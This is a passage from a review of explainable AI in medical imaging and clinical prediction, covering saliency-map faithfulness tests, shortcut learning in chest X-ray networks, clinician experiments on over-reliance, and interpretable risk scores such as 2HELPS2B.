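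All eight methods failed at least one criterion. XRAI's maps matched the location of the disease best but failed the scrambling test on both datasets. Because they could match the disease without depending much on what the network had learned, a good match alone does not show that a map reflects what the model used.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays, and the researchers scored each method against those outlines. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, which showed how far experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method. Relative to the second group, its overlap with the first outlines was on average 26.6% lower, and the brightest point of its heat map fell inside them 29.4% less often. It did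 worst on small, scattered or oddly shaped findings, and was 76.2% worse than the radiologists on lung lesions. It did better than they did on consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material).

The most informative result was for tubes, pacemakers and other devices. The network recognised them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest point landed on the device only 35.7% of the time. Either Grad-CAM misidentified the evidence the network used, or the network recognised devices from something else in the image. Saporta and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not distinguish these explanations. A map that misses the disease may therefore accurately show that the model relied on the wrong evidence.

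### Removing what the map highlights

A more direct test of faithfulness leaves the radiologist out. Researchers delete the parts of the image that a map ranks highest, a step at a time, and watch the model's score. If the map is right, the score should fall quickly. The *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC, summarises the fall:

AOPC = [ (f(x) − f(x₀)) + (f(x) − f(x₁)) + … + (f(x) − f(x_L)) ] / (L + 1)

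f(x) is the original score, x₀ is the untouched image and x_L is the image after L deletions. Suppose deleting three patches one at a time lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3 and then 0.2. The AOPC is (0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.425. If deleting patches in random order gives scores of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70, the AOPC is about 0.09, so the map did better than chance. Many studies instead report the area under the curve, where lower is better. They also add the reverse test, *insertion*, which starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked parts first.

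Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) showed in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that the result of a deletion test depends heavily on what replaces the deleted patch. They tested seven saliency methods on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. When they painted patches an extreme black, the area under the deletion curve was almost the same for Grad-CAM (0.347) as for a random order (0.355), because the black squares were so unlike real scans that the network's confidence collapsed wherever they were placed. When they made the network ignore the patches instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. The order of the two best methods also changed with the replacement. These results come from 116 test scans and a network that was right only 57% of the time, but the problem with the replacement doesn't depend on the network being accurate.

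It may also explain why Grad-CAM scored below a random order on chest X-rays in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, a 2024 study. The test retained more and more of the image in the order each map suggested, and Grad-CAM scored 0.594 against 0.683 for the random order. The study advised caution about the metric because the Grad-CAM maps looked more focused and explainable than the top-scoring ones. That is a poor reason to doubt a metric, since the tests exist because good-looking maps can be wrong. The sensitivity to filler that Poolpol and colleagues found is a better reason. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review of 124 medical imaging studies, found that standard protocols for such evaluations remain scarce. Researchers are therefore free to choose the filler and the step size, which can affect which method scores best.

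### Networks that learned the hospital instead of the disease

Explanation tools are supposed to help developers catch *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the training data but have no medical bearing on it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A network trained on both sets reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from NIH and Mount Sinai, and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Ranking the new NIH and Mount Sinai patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

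To test whether the networks exploited differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on test images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the same two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

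A network that Zech and colleagues trained to name the hospital correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps of this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But the network did not need the token. When the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. A heatmap is little use when the cue is spread across the whole image. Another network could tell the emergency department's portable X-rays from the wards' every time. The researchers learned why only by looking through the images. The two departments had scanners from different makers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

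Several teams had reported accurate COVID-19 detectors trained on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector and found that it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

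They then edited the X-rays to test whether the saliency maps were right, a step most studies of saliency maps leave out. When they swapped the left-right markers between a patient with COVID-19 and one without, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the patient with it. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that shifts this large were very unlikely to come from the editing alone. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

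| Cue | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Left-right markers in the NIH images | Heatmap of a network trained to name the hospital |
| Differences between hospitals spread across the whole image | The same network's accuracy on small regions |
| Reversed black and white in emergency images | People looking through the X-rays |
| Left-right markers and shoulder position in COVID-19 images | Heatmap, then editing the X-rays |
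| Patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam | Networks trained to predict them |

Testing at outside hospitals is missing from the table because it did not identify any cue. It did show that something was wrong and roughly how much of the accuracy was in doubt, which no heatmap could show. But outside testing can miss a shortcut entirely. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam at new hospitals, so if either was correlated with COVID-19 everywhere, a detector could rely on it and still do well in outside tests. They concluded that explanation tools should be a precondition for clinical use. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that these tools suggest where to look and editing the image establishes whether the model used the cue.

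It also matters that both teams had a good idea of what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who did not know it was there. They planted artificial shortcuts in training images, so they knew which models relied on them. The tools they tested were ineffective, especially for cues that people cannot easily see, such as a blurred background. Some maps also raised false alarms about models that used no shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, but acknowledges that the field has no accepted way of comparing the tools.

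Invisible cues are a problem in medicine. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that networks can predict a patient's race from several kinds of scan even though experts see no sign of it. Even when cues are visible, experts have to review large sets of maps by hand, which *RoentMod* (2025) tries to avoid by artificially editing X-rays.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) trained small detectors, each for one suspected shortcut, and ran them on whole datasets before anyone built a diagnostic model. It found that image sharpness and contrast alone could separate COVID-19 patients from others in COVIDx, a widely available dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) uses explanations to pick out odd groups of images or internal features, which people then check and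 label. It applies this procedure to skin cancer, bowel images, enlarged hearts and electrocardiograms.

### Models that answer in words

Newer medical systems often take an image and a question and generate a written answer. Asked about a chest X-ray, such a *vision-language model* may answer that the heart is enlarged because it takes up more than half the width of the chest. The model generates this explanation one word at a time, like all its text, and nothing in that process guarantees that its answer depended on the heart's width, even though the explanation reads like a radiologist's.

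Developers often show a heatmap of the model's *attention*, the weight it gives to each part of the image when answering. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested these maps by hiding each of 256 patches of an X-ray in turn and recording which ones changed the answer. In MedGemma, a medical model, the patches with the most attention were slightly less likely than others to matter (a correlation of −0.098, where 1 would be perfect agreement). For Qwen3-VL, a general model, the correlation was −0.117. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlation was slightly positive, at 0.061. These results suggest that attention gives almost no information about which parts of the image the answer depends on.

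The study used two ordinary X-ray classifiers to check that its measures could identify a good map, and both classifiers did better than chance. But the brightest point of one classifier's map fell inside the radiologists' outline only 37.5% of the time, compared with up to 51% for the best maps from MedGemma, which makes the check less clear-cut. Hiding patches gives stronger evidence because it tests what changes the model's answer rather than what a radiologist would have circled.

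A third model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the image, so any sentence it wrote about the outline of the heart would describe evidence that its answer almost never needed. Removing the image is an easy but severe check on written reasoning. A finer check is to change one finding, such as the size of the heart, and see whether the answer and the stated reason change together.

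Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a large scale in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. They started with X-rays on which experts had boxed a finding, and kept only questions that a model answered correctly. They then used an image editor to erase the finding, and kept the case only if the answer flipped. Finally, they edited the rest of the image and kept the case only if the answer stayed the same. This left 3,940 cases across six models in which the boxed area demonstrably produced the answer. In 2,060 of them the model wrote out step-by-step reasoning before answering, and in the rest it answered immediately.

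None of 11 existing explanation methods reliably found the boxed area, whether or not the models wrote out their reasoning. When models answered directly, the highest average overlap on one set of X-rays was 39%, but the method that achieved it had marked almost the whole image, which necessarily included the right area. Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, covers one anatomical region at a time, such as the left lung or the heart, and measures how much less likely the model's original words become. It reached 54% on that set, which is also the source of its list of regions. Its lead was largest there. On another set, it scored 15% and led by about one percentage point.

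MedFocus can also test written reasoning against the image, because it records the change in likelihood for every word. If covering the heart leaves "the heart is enlarged" just as likely as before, the sentence did not come from the picture of the heart. This would not test for other things that might have shaped the explanation, such as the wording of the question.

### Reading the features inside a model

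All the tools so far explain a model by relating its output to its input. A different approach tries to give meaning to what happens in between. The state of a network's layer for a given patient is a long list of numbers, and a single number in it usually has no clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild this list as a sum of a few entries from a much larger dictionary:

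h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here h is the layer's state, each d is a dictionary entry, called a *feature*, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes most of the f's to zero. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing, such as fluid around the lung, so they can see which features the model used for a diagnosis. They usually name a feature by looking at the cases that activate it, so they may see what they expect to see, as with a heatmap. Changing the feature and watching the output gives stronger evidence.

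The MedGemma model sometimes changed its answer when someone rephrased the question. Earlier work traced this to a feature in layer 17, and Sadanandan and Behzadan built on it by retraining only layers 15 to 19, which made the answers steadier. But the retrained model's attention still did not match the image patches that mattered. A version with all its layers retrained changed its answers least, though it gave the same answer without the image up to 77.9% of the time. Relying less on the X-ray can make a model's answers more consistent. The internal feature helped locate the fault, but only a test on the images showed that the retraining had not directed the model's attention to the right place.

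### What passing a test establishes

A hospital can draw a definite conclusion when a map clearly fails a test. If the map looks the same after the network has been scrambled, it does not show what the network learned. If hiding the map's brightest area doesn't change the diagnosis but hiding a dull area reverses it, the map is wrong about that patient.

Passing one of these tests shows much less than failing one. Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, so a test can only check for one property a correct map would have, and many different maps may have that property. Most scores are also averages, so a tool that does well over 1,000 X-rays may still be wrong about the next one. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, adds that the usual metrics often fail to check whether the model relies on shortcuts. If a model relies on the left-right marker on an X-ray,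 a map that highlights the marker would rightly do well on a deletion test, even though the model is using a shortcut.

Xiong and colleagues came closest to having the correct answer, because they kept only the cases where they could establish what the model had used. But this excluded every case where the model was wrong or relied on something outside the experts' box, and those are the cases where a doctor most needs a trustworthy explanation.

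## Experiments with clinicians who were shown explanations

A heatmap can be faithful to a model without helping the doctor, and an unfaithful one might help by drawing her attention to a part of the X-ray she had skipped. Tests of faithfulness therefore can't show whether explanations improve decisions. To find out, researchers compare clinicians' answers on cases with and without explanations. The cases where the model is wrong matter most, because hospitals keep a doctor in charge partly to catch the model's errors.

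### A biased model with an obvious fault

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, in a study published in the journal JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, each clinician read nine written cases, or *vignettes*, about patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two vignettes came without AI, to set a baseline, six came with a model's ratings of the three diagnoses, and one came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the ratings alone and 226 to see them with a heatmap of the X-ray.

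Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Without AI, the clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

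| | Ratings alone | Ratings and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the model was biased, showing clinicians the heatmap recovered about a fifth of the accuracy they had lost. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that this gain of 2.3 points was not statistically significant. Clinicians lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

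Jabbour and colleagues had expected the heatmaps to do better, because they had made the fault easy to see. For patients over 80, the biased model's heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which do not indicate pneumonia. The heatmaps accurately showed the wrong evidence the model was using, but the clinicians followed the model anyway. Nearly 67% of them had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, and some may have thought an odd bright patch came from the image rather than the model. The researchers thought that clinicians might need more training with heatmaps, or that text might work better than images.

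### How to measure over-reliance

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is how far the model changes what a person does. *Over-reliance* means relying on the model when it is worse than the clinician, and *under-reliance* means disregarding it when it is better. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance by the *weight of advice*:

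weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a sonographer estimates from an ultrasound image that a pregnancy is at 200 days, the model says 210, and she settles on 207. She moved 7 of the 10 days toward the model's estimate, so the weight is 0.7. If the true figure is 201 days, she has over-relied on the model, because her first estimate was closer than the model's.

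For a diagnosis, the simplest method is to split the clinicians' accuracy by whether the model was right. If the model is right in a share p of cases, then

average accuracy = p × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

Suppose a model reads 1,000 chest X-rays and gets 900 right. The 100 errors are all cancers that it missed. Doctors read the same X-rays with the model's help, first without explanations and then with them:

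| | Model right (900) | Model wrong (100) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 810 correct (90%) | 50 correct (50%) | 860 correct (86%) |
| With explanations | 855 correct (95%) | 30 correct (30%) | 885 correct (88.5%) |

With explanations, the doctors miss 70 of the 100 cancers instead of 50, although the last column alone makes the explanations look like a success. If the 45 extra correct readings mostly spare healthy people a second scan, the explanations do more harm than good. This harm is easier to overlook when the model is better, because its errors count less towards the average.

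An experiment with 220 American physicians in 2022 found a similar pattern, though its evidence on the model's errors is weak. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated assistant called ChestAId, which was right about six and wrong about two. One group saw boxes around the parts of the image that supposedly led to the advice. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, for comparison. Radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation, so the explanations probably looked more sensible than many that real models produce. When the advice was right, the physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time and the others 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Over all the cases, the physicians who saw boxes were correct about 76% of the time and the others about 71%.

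The physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, but the type of explanation made no significant difference to how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt. Everyone in this experiment read the X-rays with advice, so it cannot show how much harm the wrong advice did compared with having none.

Doctors also over-rely on suggestions that come without explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among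 the very experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Some experiments cannot detect over-reliance on AI advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), for example, covers only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made participants follow it more often would have improved their accuracy.

### Feeling surer without doing better

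Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles and names the features that dermatologists look for. Compared with AI support without explanations, the explanations made dermatologists significantly more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system. Their accuracy was also slightly higher, but not significantly. Doctors who become more confident without becoming more accurate may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

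Nicolson and colleagues had ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimate the length of a pregnancy by eye from ultrasound images, first unaided, then with a model's estimate, and then with explanations as well. The explanations compared parts of the image with parts of images from the training data. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and then to 14.3 with explanations, though the second drop was not significant. The model on its own was off by 9.4 days. Participants' confidence in their estimates rose slightly at each stage, but their trust in the model did not. Agreement with the statement "I distrust the algorithm" moved from 2.5 to 3.1 on a five-point scale, a change just short of significance.

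Participants varied widely around these averages. With explanations, one participant's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate when shown explanations. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit, though participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve. In the final stage, participants under-relied on the model (ignored a better estimate) more than twice as often as they over-relied on it (accepted a worse one). Ten people are too few to establish how common either pattern is. The task was also unfamiliar, since sonographers normally measure the fetus rather than judge its age by eye.

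Doctors' stated trust can also be a poor guide to what they do. The University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes* describes research by Marzyeh Ghassemi, a critic of explanation tools, on how people use advice they believe comes from a machine. Experts rated such advice as less reliable than advice from a person, but it swayed their decisions as much as novices'.

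Researchers still often ask whether explanations raise trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a 2024 review, found seven such studies in medical imaging. Trust rose in four and hardly changed in two, and the last had no clear result. These results are hard to interpret because higher trust is good only if the model is reliable, and more trust in the biased pneumonia model would have made Jabbour's clinicians less accurate.

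### Experiments that found better decisions

The melanoma team got a clearer result in its second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), which gave 76 dermatologists 16 images each, half of them melanomas. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that a reader gets right, was 79.9% using the AI without explanations and 82.7% with them, a gain unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

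Two changes from the first experiment may explain the better result. The system was more accurate, and it displayed only its highest-confidence explanation instead of all of them. The order of the phases may also have helped, because every dermatologist saw the images with the plain AI first and then the same images with explanations. Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists looked harder at an image when they disagreed with the system. When the system was wrong, however, the two phases did not differ significantly.

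It is unclear why these explanations worked. The network produces the diagnosis and the list of features as separate outputs, so the listed features may not be the reason for the diagnosis. The list may still have helped dermatologists by reminding them of something to check, even if it didn't reflect how the network reached its diagnosis.

Radiologists gained more in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024). They looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, one group using a black-box AI and the other an AI that explained its output. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% for the first group and 83.8% for the second (P = 0.010), and the gain remained after adjustment for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and speed. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. If balanced accuracy was calculated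 from that percentage, the share of healthy X-rays that radiologists correctly cleared rose from about 68% to 77%. Jabbour's clinicians, by contrast, raised more false alarms when they used the biased model. Explanations may make it easier to dismiss a suspicion when the model is sound, but still fail to stop clinicians from accepting a false one when it is biased.

In other experiments, most of the gain in clinicians' accuracy came from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a saliency map as well. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the saliency map raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

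A few experiments have tested both correct and incorrect recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, cites one in which clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But the review also links that experiment and two others to over-reliance or related biases, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or had little time. As the 1,000 X-rays illustrate, an overall score can improve while people become too ready to agree.

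Whether an explanation helps also depends on the kind of error. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists used several types of explanation from an AI that judged a cancer's stage, or how far it had spread. One type let them check individual lesions and catch mistakes there, but it didn't let them check how the system had got from the lesions to the stage.

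### Written reasons from language models

A language model can give its reasons in sentences that a doctor can check against what she knows, which might overcome the weakness Jabbour and colleagues suspected in heatmaps. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, and typed each diagnosis in their own words. The radiologists were randomly assigned to one of four groups: no AI, a plain answer from the language model GPT-4, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

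The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, 7.2 higher than those with the plain answer and 9.7 higher than those with the list. Neither the plain answer nor the list gave a significant gain over having no AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors spot and correct the model's errors.

The study's error figures support this only in comparison with the list. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it 30% of the time. Those who saw the plain answer followed it 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the few words that came with it were accurate. Those who saw the list followed it 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because five named options look complete and discourage doctors from considering others. So the reasoning made radiologists no better at rejecting wrong answers than hardly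 any explanation did. It did make them somewhat more likely to accept right answers, which they did 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90%.

Part of the gain may also have come from better answers. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, against 15 with the plain answer. Spitzer and colleagues found that the advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when they adjusted statistically for whether the model's answers and explanations were correct, but disappeared when they kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, the radiologists scored 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the plain answer and 77.6% without AI. They point out that this second test also discards the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference.

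GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists on these 20 cases, so a radiologist would have done better by always agreeing with it. The clinicians who saw Jabbour's biased model would have been more accurate if they had ignored it, but neither group could tell from the explanations alone whether following the model would help.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) is the closest counterpart to Jabbour's experiment. It covers physicians who saw a language model's list of possible diagnoses for patients with rare blood diseases. Less experienced physicians improved markedly, but specialists did not. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model's answers were biased, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

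The format of an AI's explanation seems to affect doctors' trust and mental effort more than their decisions. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 general practitioners 40 lung cases, with the AI's reasons shown as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors trusted highlighted text most and found decision trees the least mentally demanding, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. They chose from three possible answers and were right more than 95% of the time even when the AI was less reliable, which left little room for any format to improve accuracy. The experiment also had no condition without an explanation.

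### From vignettes to patients

Almost all of this evidence comes from people working at a screen who knew their mistakes would harm nobody. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised evidence on language models comes from fixed text cases or structured tasks, where the doctor does not have to decide what to ask next. A few researchers have used more realistic settings. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), intensive-care physicians examined mannequins with simulated sepsis and received safe and unsafe recommendations from an AI, while an experimenter playing the nurse asked them what fluids and drugs to give.

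The mix of cases is artificial too. Half of the images in the melanoma experiment were melanomas, whereas most moles in a clinic are harmless. ChestAId was wrong in a quarter of its cases, and the mammogram system in 12 of 40. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Doctors who see an error every few cases may learn to be careful within an hour, and would then be less careful with a good model that fails once a week. On the other hand, a doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, ask a colleague or wait for another test, and she is responsible for the outcome.

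Most participants also had little time to learn what an explanation looks like when the model is failing. Radiologists train for years to read X-rays, so they probably can't read a heatmap well after a short introduction. Training might therefore help, but single-session experiments can't measure how much, or whether doctors grow more careful or more complacent over months of use. Even within one experiment, Nicolson's participants became less comfortable with using such a model in their own work, with ratings falling from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale.

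In the 2026 review of imaging, only eight studies (15.7%) had a low risk of bias. The most rigorous of these randomly assigned 118 people to one of three types of explanation. One type scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not experts.

The experiments above also scored clinicians' answers, not what happened to patients. Balanced accuracy can count a missed melanoma the same as a needless biopsy, although the missed melanoma may kill the patient. To measure the effect on patients, hospitals would have to use the same model with explanations on some wards and without them on others, then compare missed diagnoses, unnecessary treatment and deaths. London asked for similar trials of the models themselves. Trials of explanations would need to be very large. If a model is wrong about 5% of patients, and explanations lead doctors to correct one in ten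 of those errors, that is only one corrected error per 200 patients.

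## Interpretable models compared with black boxes on clinical data

Interpretable models avoid the problem of unfaithful explanations, but they would be a poor choice if they missed more disease. Developers can test Rudin's claim that these models perform as well as black boxes by training one of each kind on the same patients and comparing their predictions for other patients.

### A seizure score worked out on paper

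People with severe brain injuries or infections can have seizures without visible movement. Hospitals look for them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, sometimes for days. Recording ties up equipment and specialist staff, so doctors want to know which patients can safely stop. *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (2017) introduced a point score for this, 2HELPS2B, built from 5,427 recordings at three hospitals.

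| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or repeating discharges on both sides independently | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| Any repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure, or a recent event that looked like one | 1 |

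A total of 0 means a risk of about 5%, 1 means 12%, 2 means 27%, 3 means 50%, 4 means 73%, 5 means 88%, and anything higher means more than 95%.

Suppose a woman is unconscious after a fall. Her EEG shows discharges that recur on the left side of her brain (1 point), about 2.5 times a second (1 point). A paramedic saw her arm jerking and suspected a seizure (1 point). Her total is 3, which means a 50% risk of seizure. If her doctor learns that she was only shivering, he can take off a point, and the risk falls to 27%. He can also see that she should still have at least 24 hours of EEG recording, which the score's developers recommend for any total of 2 or more.

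A computer chose the items and the points. The method, RiskSLIM, comes from Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*. It converts a total into a risk with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(3 − total)), where the 3 is also learned from the data, and searches for the points that minimise

loss + C × (number of items)

The loss serves the same purpose as in training a network, C is a small penalty for each extra item, and the points must be small whole numbers. Developers have more often fitted an ordinary logistic regression and rounded its weights, which can make the predicted risks much less accurate. On 961 mammogram records, Ustun and Rudin found an average gap of 10.5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk with rounding, compared with 5.0 for their method.

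RiskSLIM can also prove that no better score exists within the limits its users set, so they can find out how much a limit reduces performance. Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital asked for a simpler seizure score with at most four inputs and some other restrictions. The best score within those limits had an AUC of 0.801, compared with 0.819 for the six-item score.

Struck, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of machine learning models for seizure prediction in hospitalized patients*, compared 2HELPS2B with a neural network, using 7,716 recordings with about 40 possible inputs each. They trained both methods on 60% of the recordings and tested them on the other 3,087. RiskSLIM chose the same six items and the same points as before. On the test patients, the neural network's AUC was 0.85 and 2HELPS2B's was 0.83, a small difference but very unlikely to be due to chance.

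The 2HELPS2B score was nevertheless more useful for deciding who could stop being recorded early. About 97% of the patients whom each model put below a 5% risk had no seizure, but 2HELPS2B put 43% of all patients in that group and the network put 38%. With 2HELPS2B, roughly 150 more people in the test set could have stopped early. The AUC averages over every possible cut-off, so a model can have the higher AUC and still do worse at the cut-off that doctors use.

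This comparison favours the score in one respect, because both models worked from named findings that specialists had extracted from each EEG recording, not from the raw trace. The result shows that a network gains little once experts have interpreted the recordings, but a network trained on the raw trace might detect patterns that the experts' terms don't cover.

The score also held up on new patients. In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) tested it on 2,111 patients at six centres and found an AUC of 0.804. The observed risks were slightly higher than predicted: 15% for a total of 1, 34% for 2 and 55% for 3. This is easy to see and fix with a point score, since a hospital only needs to update the risk listed for each total. The need for an EEG is a harder limit, because continuous recording remains underused even in developed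 countries, according to *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, which applies the score to routine recordings.

### Curves in place of points

Point scores are crude about measurements. A cut-off at 65 treats people aged 64 and 66 very differently, and people aged 66 and 90 the same. A *generalized additive model* (GAM) replaces the points with curves:

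g(E[y]) = β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so its expected value, E[y], is the patient's risk of death. The function g turns a risk p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which the contributions add up. β is the starting value, which reflects the average risk, and each fᵢ is a curve learned in training for one input, such as age.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained such a model to predict deaths from pneumonia. An average risk of about 10% gives a starting value of −2.2 in log-odds. On the model's curves, being over 85 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else about the patient contributes, the total is −0.85, or a risk of 30%. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, the age curve subtracts 0.25 instead, and the risk is 19%.

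In a model of this form, changing one input by a given amount always changes the log-odds by the same amount, whatever the other inputs are. The two rival explanations of the readmission patient's 82%, one from changing single entries and one from Shapley values, would therefore agree on the log-odds scale. But some risks depend on combinations of inputs. In the pneumonia data, for example, cancer raised the risk most for the youngest adults. To capture such effects, Caruana and colleagues added terms for pairs of inputs, which a doctor can read as heatmaps, and called the result a GA2M. Their pneumonia model had 46 curves and ten heatmaps.

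### The asthma finding

The pneumonia data came from a large American project in the mid-1990s to identify low-risk patients who could safely stay at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers refused to use them on patients.

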